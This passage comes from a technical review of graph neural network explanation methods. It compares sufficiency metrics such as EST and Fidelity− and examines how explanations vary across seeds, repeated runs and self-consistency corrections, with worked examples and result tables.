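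A metric could also get a high rejection rate by rejecting every explanation. To check, Azzolin and colleagues trained the same models to show everything relevant: all the blue nodes when blue was in the majority, all the red nodes otherwise, or the whole digit and its surroundings. These explanations are sufficient by construction, so a sufficiency metric should reject almost none of them.

| Metric | RBGV | Digits |
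|---|---|---|
| Fidelity− | 1% | 1–22% |
| Swapped remainder | 76–93% | 35–86% |
| Counterfactual fidelity | 13–57% | 7–93% |
| Robust Fidelity− | 0–1% | 1–15% |
| EST | 1% | 1–7% |

The swap metric rejects most of these good explanations, so its 99% on MUTAG is weak evidence that it can detect bad ones. On RBGV, it probably rejects them because the swap can change which colour is in the majority. Suppose a graph has 12 blue nodes and 5 red ones, and the explanation shows the 12 blue ones. The swap might replace the rest of the graph with the remainder of a larger one, which had 30 blue nodes and 20 red ones and whose explanation also took its blue nodes. The new graph then has 12 blue nodes and 20 red ones, so the model's answer should change.

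### The extension sufficiency test (EST)

The older metrics each permit one type of alteration, and a false explanation can survive by being immune to that type. EST permits every way of removing things outside the explanation:

EST(G_S, G) = max over all G′ with G_S ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(prediction on G, prediction on G′)

where d is a distance between predictions. It takes the worst case instead of an average, so that many harmless removals can't hide one that matters.

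Trying every G′ is feasible only for tiny graphs, so the practical version uses random sampling. It keeps the whole explanation, includes each other node with probability 0.5, and then keeps every other edge between included nodes with probability 0.5. At 50 samples per explanation, auditing the 500 test graphs of RBGV takes 25,000 runs of the model, which is manageable for small graphs. The auditor needs only the model's predictions, whereas counterfactual fidelity also needs its raw scores.

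EST catches only about half of the violet and green nodes because of how it samples. If a model counts perfectly and a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, removing half the nodes at random makes blue lose its majority in about 3% of samples, so 50 samples have a 77% chance of exposing the false explanation. With 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, blue loses its majority in about one sample in 20,000, and the false explanation nearly always passes. More samples help when the counts are close. For GSAT on RBGV, EST's rejection rate kept rising with the number of samples, to about 65%, while the other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17%.

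In theory EST is stricter than this. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, if EST tested every G′, it would accept all prime implicant explanations, which keep the label whatever else is added back. It would reject any explanation that doesn't preserve the label by itself, as well as the smallest label-preserving subgraphs unless they are also prime implicants. The proof relies on testing the explanation alone as one G′. With 100 nodes outside the explanation, the sampler has a 1 in 2^100 chance of drawing that graph. Fidelity− tests it in a single run, so using both metrics would add almost no computation.

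EST doesn't solve distribution shift. It may reject a faithful explanation because half a molecule is unlike the model's training data. The researchers accept this because they consider accepting a false explanation worse. On digits, the low rejection rate for good explanations suggests the problem is small, although those explanations were large and left less to remove. MUTAG had no such check, so some of the 94–97% may come from the model's response to broken molecules.

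Nor can EST detect padding. An explanation that includes the real evidence along with irrelevant material passes, and the whole graph always passes.

EST also generally rejected more unfaithful explanations than the older tests on models that nobody had manipulated. In the normal training run on RBGV where GSAT showed a single blue or red node as its explanation, EST rejected 58.7% of the explanations. Fidelity− rejected 0.9% and robust Fidelity− rejected none, because one blue node is enough to preserve the answer "more blue". EST had little advantage on the digits with coloured corners, where it rejected 54% of GSAT's explanations and 51% of SMGNN's, against 45% and 51% for Fidelity−. Each test accepted roughly half of the explanations that concealed the colours.

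### Ten criteria, or generalisation

Proszewska and Siddharth doubt that one number is enough. Their framework, AIM, has ten measures: two for agreement with annotations, five for explanations of single predictions, including sufficiency and necessity, and three for the general patterns a model has learned. They leave out sparsity because it can favor explanations that omit something important. Like EST, AIM's sufficiency measure samples graphs between the explanation and the full graph, but it averages the results. In the example with 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, a violet node would get a sufficiency of about 0.97 if AIM sampled graphs the way EST does, whereas EST would probably reject it.

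AIM is designed to compare models, where raw changes in output can mislead because some models respond more sharply than others to any change. On BA-2Motifs, an ordinary GIN explained with Integrated Gradients had an overlap of 0.51 with the annotated nodes. Among the models with built-in interpretability, GKNN, which compares neighbourhoods with learned graph patterns, reached 0.49, and the other three scored between 0.26 and 0.33. Altering the learned patterns often had little effect on the explanations of single predictions, which suggests that the models rely on those patterns less than their design implies. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-off in each experiment to maximise either the overlap or the sum of sufficiency and necessity.

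Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, judge an explainer by whether its explanations help to train a better model. They find the subgraph that an explainer highlights most often, mark every occurrence of it in the training graphs, and train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes. Then they test it on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules:

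EGS = (performance with guidance − performance without) / performance without

The explanation-generalisation score (EGS) is 5% if the plain network scores 80% and the guided one 84%. The score is based on the idea that a true cause of the label should still predict it when everything else changes.

Guidance from annotated explanations improved generalisation in every reported case with GAT as the network, by up to 10.6%. Guidance from eight post-hoc explainers generally helped less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each reported score is the highest of several test conditions, which pushes even random differences above zero. With GIN, guidance from annotations lowered performance in some tests on one set of molecules. Many explainers scored exactly zero on a task about triangles because their most common subgraph was a path of three nodes. That path occurs almost everywhere,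 so every node was marked and the penalty had nothing to act on. The experiments required training 11,200 models, which makes this check impractical for a single explanation.

EGS also measures something different from the other metrics. Suppose a model classifies Spurious-Motif graphs by their base. A faithful explainer would highlight the base, and the guided network would learn to rely on it. The network would then perform much worse on graphs where the base no longer matches the label, so the explainer would get a poor score even though it described the model correctly.

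## Whether explanations stay the same across seeds, inputs and repeated runs

Two networks that differ only in their random seed can be equally accurate and still get different explanations. The explanation of a single network can also change when the explainer starts from different random values, when the graph changes slightly, or when a self-explainable model runs again on the subgraph it has just selected. Some of these differences are errors, but others may correctly reflect how two networks differ.

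### Projecting a fixed model onto small subgraphs

Post-hoc explanation has two stages. Ordinary training first finds the network f that maximises I(f(G);Y) on whole graphs. The explainer then keeps f fixed and looks for an extractor that

maximises I(f(G_S);Y), where G_S must be one of the permitted subgraphs

Miao and colleagues call the second stage a one-step projection. Ordinary training doesn't limit the information a network uses, so it usually produces a network that needs the whole graph. In one step, the explainer then restricts the input to a permitted subgraph, losing as little information about the label as it can. Joint training would adjust the network too, and so could find a better combination of network and subgraph. Because the explainer can't change the network, the result depends on which network ordinary training happened to produce.

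Miao and colleagues point out that the network was trained on whole graphs, so its output on a fragment may be a poor guide to what the fragment indicates about the label. They saw this with GNNExplainer on BA-2Motifs, where the training loss stayed high and the explanations were mediocre. They add that optimising harder can lower the loss, but the extractor may do this by selecting features that separate the classes only by coincidence in the training data.

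The second problem appeared on Mutag, where PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first five to ten epochs, while their loss was still high. Further training reduced the loss but made the explanations much worse. Miao and colleagues suspect that this is why the original papers recommend training for only a few epochs. Someone working on a new problem has no annotated explanations to show when to stop.

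### Scores over ten networks

When Miao and colleagues compared these methods with GSAT, they explained a newly trained network in each of the ten runs. The networks had accuracies near 100% on BA-2Motifs and 90% on Mutag. The table compares the interpretation AUCs from these runs, in per cent, with those that *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* had reported for a selected network.

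| Method and data set | Ten networks | One selected network |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, BA-2Motifs | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 74.2 |
| GNNExplainer, Mutag | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 72.7 |
| PGExplainer, BA-2Motifs | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 92.6 |
| PGExplainer, Mutag | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 87.3 |

PGExplainer's result on Mutag is the most worrying. If its scores are roughly normally distributed, about one network in four would get explanations that rank edges worse than chance. The best of ten such networks would score about 87% on average, almost exactly the earlier score, so picking the best network could explain the whole gap. GNNExplainer's earlier scores are about two standard deviations above its new averages, which is more than picking the best of ten would usually give, so something else in the set-up probably differed too.

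Training the two parts together doesn't guarantee stable scores either. SIB and DIR both do this, but each had a standard deviation of more than 28 points on one of these two sets, so joint training alone can't explain GSAT's consistency.

Post-hoc methods are meant to describe the network they are given, so some of the spread in the table may come from accurate explanations of ten different networks. If one network recognises mutagenic molecules by an NO2 group and another by a carbon ring joined to that group, correct explanations of the two would differ. The explanation of the second would get a lower AUC because the annotation leaves out the ring.

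How much this variation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Miao and colleagues want to find the part of the graph that determines the label, and a chemist with the same aim has reason to distrust an answer that changes with the network's seed. An engineer checking a deployed model, however, needs an explanation of that model. GSAT can't provide one, because its explanations apply only to the model trained jointly with its explainer.

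This reply works less well for the longer training runs on Mutag, where the network stayed the same while the explanations moved away from the annotation. They may have moved towards something the network used. Overfitting seems more likely to me, but we can't tell from AUC which happened.

### GNNExplainer on random graphs

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, tested how far GNNExplainer's results depend on the network's design and seed. They examined its feature mask rather than its subgraphs, because their graphs contain no characteristic motif. Each node had four features:

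- its degree, or number of links
- its clustering coefficient, the share of its pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its core number, the largest k for which the node belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least k links

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained three graph neural network architectures with one to four layers on two tasks, then changed the size of the internal representations or the random seed. The first task was to distinguish Erdős–Rényi graphs, which place links at random, from Barabási–Albert graphs, which have a few highly connected hubs. The second was to tell apart three groups of randomised copies of four real networks: the internet, US airports, human protein interactions and an online web of trust. The first group preserved only the number of nodes and links. The second also preserved every node's degree (its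 number of links). The third preserved all of this and how often nodes of given degrees link to each other.

Every network classified the graphs perfectly, but the feature importances varied with the architecture, depth, representation size and seed, sometimes extremely so with the seed. On the first task, the only consistent result was that the clustering coefficient had low importance. In theory, degree should have mattered most, since the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, but in many of the networks core number and the neighbours' average degree mattered at least as much.

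The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than the variation is. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node adds three links, almost every node has a core number of 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with the same number of links, about 6% of nodes have fewer than three links and so must have a lower core number. A graph neural network can therefore use core number to separate the classes, and an explainer that gives core number a high score may be right.

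Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov suggest two possible reasons why the seed affects the importances. Training may produce a network that relies on different features, or GNNExplainer may find a different mask. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, because changing the seed meant training a new network. They conclude that, either way, these importances can't support general claims about what distinguishes the classes.

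### Repeated runs on one network

*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) measures how much explanations vary because of the explainer's randomness alone. It runs the explainer five times on the same prediction, with different starting values, and compares the six highest-scoring edges from each run. The table gives the average distance between runs, before and after adding a term that aligns the network's internal representations of the subgraph and the full graph.

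| Explainer and data set | Standard loss | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, Tree-Grid | 4.39 | 2.13 |
| PGExplainer, Tree-Grid | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| GNNExplainer, Mutag | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| PGExplainer, Mutag | 3.42 | 1.15 |

This distance is usually defined as the number of edges that appear in only one of the two sets. By that definition, a distance of 4.78 means that two runs of GNNExplainer share between three and four of their six edges. Two random choices of six edges from a 30-edge molecule would share about one, so the runs agree far more than they would by chance but would still produce visibly different pictures.

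These differences can't reflect a change in the network, but they need not all be mistakes. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, the starting values can determine which one GNNExplainer keeps. Each picture would then show a sufficient explanation but omit the alternative. PGExplainer may be more consistent because it trains one scoring network on many graphs, so chance effects in any one graph have less influence.

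### Small changes to the graph

Small changes to a graph can alter its explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, therefore treat stability as a separate goal, alongside fidelity and the presence of familiar motifs. The user decides how much weight to give each goal.

Their method generates altered versions of the graph by random walks and keeps the ones most similar to the original. It searches for an explanation of each version, with only fidelity and motifs as goals. It then searches the original graph for a subgraph that does well on both goals and also resembles the explanations of the altered versions. Both searches use Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does.

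The results were more stable than SubgraphX's on MUTAG and BA-2Motifs. This is unsurprising because SubgraphX doesn't optimise stability. The researchers also averaged the two methods' stability over different sets of graphs. Their stability score gives more weight to altered versions of a graph whose explanations have high fidelity or familiar motifs, so it isn't independent of the other two goals. An explanation also shouldn't always stay the same when the graph is altered. Removing one bond can destroy the group that makes a molecule mutagenic, and if the prediction changes as a result, the explanation should change too.

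### Redundant edges in self-explainable models

Self-explainable models also give different explanations when trained with different seeds. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to redundancy. When the penalty on the explanation is weak, the extractor can give high scores to edges that the prediction doesn't need, and these edges may differ between training runs.

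Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy encourages spare edges in the explanation, because a few of them rarely make predictions worse. The size of the explanation needed also varies between graphs, so a penalty loose enough for the largest explanations leaves room for spare edges in the others. Tai and colleagues found redundancy hard to eliminate, so they proposed reducing its effect by combining the scores of several independently trained models.

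Suppose a graph has a six-edge house and 24 background edges, and the penalty allows ten edges. Each model marks the house and four background edges at random. Any two models agree on the house but share, on average, fewer than one of their four background edges. After averaging five models, the house edges score 1 and the background edges about 0.17. Typically, at most one background edge is marked by three or more models.

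Averaging works here because the models make independent mistakes. It would not remove an irrelevant edge that every model prefers. The averaged explanation doesn't describe any one of the five models. If one of them used an unneeded edge, averaging hides it, which helps someone studying the data but could mislead someone auditing that model. Training five models also takes five times as much computation as training one.

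### Running a model on its own explanation

Another check takes less computation because it uses only one trained model. The extractor scores the graph, the model applies those scores as a mask, and the extractor scores the masked graph. If the two sets of scores differ, the model is self-inconsistent. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that scores changed mainly on edges outside the annotated explanation and stayed similar on the annotated edges.

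They argue that a faithful explanation must be self-consistent, meaning that if the subgraph preserves the prediction, the extractor should select the same subgraph when run on it again. Preserving the prediction doesn't guarantee this, because two different subgraphs can lead to the same output. Self-consistency also doesn't make an explanation informative. A model that gives every edge a score of 1 leaves the graph unchanged, so it is self-consistent and preserves every prediction, but it doesn't show which edges matter.

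Training for self-consistency seems to help. Tai and colleagues first train a model normally, then freeze the GNN and fine-tune the extractor and classifier with an extra loss, the absolute difference between the two masks. In a case study of five independently trained SMGNNs, the explanations were more alike and closer to the annotation after fine-tuning. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* uses a similar consistency loss for GSAT, after finding that running the model repeatedly on its own masks brought no reliable improvement with the original loss.

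In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai and colleagues trace the problem to message passing. The extractor scores an edge from the representations of its two end nodes. Those representations depend on the surrounding edges, so they change when those edges are masked.

Nitroethane shows the effect in the simplified two-layer network. Suppose the first explanation keeps the carbon–carbon bond and the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds but drops the carbon–nitrogen bond. These are the counts of carbon, nitrogen and oxygen that the extractor would receive in each run:

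| Atom | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| End carbon | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Middle carbon | (5, 2, 2) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Nitrogen | (3, 4, 4) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Each oxygen | (1, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 3) |

If the carbon–carbon bond scored high because of the nearby nitrogen, its score will fall in the second run, since neither carbon retains any trace of nitrogen. The nitrogen–oxygen bonds still have the counts that identify them as part of a nitro group, so their scores can stay high.

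### Why only some edges change

Tai and colleagues propose that a trained extractor reliably gives high scores to edges it has learned are important and low scores to edges it has learned are unimportant. They suggest that it has learned nothing definite about the remaining edges, so the scores of those edges depend on their surroundings and can change between runs.

The size penalty affects how many edges fall into each group. With a weak penalty, the extractor can leave many unimportant edges with arbitrary scores. A stronger penalty gives more of these edges reliably low scores. If the penalty is too strong, the extractor can't give even the important edges reliably high scores, and the predictions get worse.

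Tai and colleagues tested this with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs. For each edge, they compared the change in its score with the average change in its neighbours' scores. Under a weak penalty, these changes were more closely related for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, the relationship strengthened for important edges, and at the highest setting it could be stronger than for unimportant edges. Accuracy was about 95–97% under the weaker penalties, 93% at a penalty weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1.

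This pattern fits the proposal but doesn't confirm it. Neighbouring edges share a node, so a change in that node's representation can change both edges' scores whether or not the three groups exist. The accuracy figures come from one model on one synthetic data set, but they show that tightening the penalty to reduce redundancy can lower accuracy.

### Lowering the scores of unstable edges

Tai and colleagues call their correction self-denoising. If an edge scores m₁ in the first run and m₂ in the second, its new score is

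max(0, (1 − η|m₁ − m₂|) × m₁)

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose η is 1, an important edge scores 0.80 and then 0.78, and an unimportant one scores 0.85 and then 0.35. Their new scores are 0.78 and 0.43, so the important edge moves ahead. Tai and colleagues found that values of η around 0.5 or 1 usually work well.

The correction raised the average interpretation AUC in all 16 combinations of four models and four data sets. These are the results for three of the models, in per cent, where 3MR and Benzene are two further sets of molecules:

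| Model | BA-2Motifs | 3MR | Benzene | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 99.3 → 99.5 | 97.3 → 98.7 | 83.5 → 87.4 | 91.7 → 93.1 |
| CAL | 98.6 → 98.7 | 96.3 → 97.7 | 77.6 → 79.1 | 96.4 → 96.9 |
| GSAT | 99.3 → 99.4 | 98.4 → 99.2 | 90.7 → 92.2 | 99.0 → 99.1 |

Many of the gains are small because the scores were already close to 100%. GAT gained the most, 3.9 points. It has no penalty on the size or information content of its explanations, so it has the most redundancy to remove. The correction needs one extra run, which adds 4–6% to the computing time. Correcting each model before combining them in an ensemble also gave better results than an ensemble alone.

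The correction's effect on faithfulness is less clear. With GAT on Mutagenicity, the share of predictions that changed when the model received only the explanation rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Tai and colleagues point out that GAT's original explanations kept 89% of the total edge weight, which makes a prediction easy to preserve, and that the corrected masks are unlike those the classifier trained on. Both points are reasonable, but the model may also have used some of the edges that the correction suppressed. If so, the cleaner explanations describe the model less accurately.

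Fine-tuning the classifier on the corrected masks for ten epochs raised accuracy by up to eight points. Accuracy improved for every combination of method and dataset except GSAT on BA-2Motifs, where it was already 100%. The largest gain was for CAL on BA-2Motifs, where accuracy rose from 91.9% to 92.2% after the correction alone and to 99.8% after fine-tuning.

### Stable explanations that are wrong

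An explanation can pass these stability tests and still have nothing to do with the model's decision. In the RBGV example from Azzolin and colleagues, the extractor marks a violet node to signal that blue nodes outnumber red ones. Suppose there are 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, and the second run uses a soft mask that gives background nodes a weight of 0.3. The blue nodes then count for 18 and the red ones for 12, so the extractor marks the violet node again. The explanation is perfectly self-consistent, and self-denoising would leave it unchanged.

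A hard mask would expose this explanation, because when only the violet node is left, blue nodes no longer outnumber red ones and the extractor switches to green. But it would not expose a green node, which passes this check for the same reason that it passes sufficiency tests.

Comparing seeds could reveal the code if one training run used violet for positive graphs and another used green, but not if every run settled on the same code. Seeds can also disagree without either explanation being false, since two runs may each have found a different nitro group that is enough for the prediction. Telling these cases apart requires altering the rest of the graph and checking whether the prediction changes.
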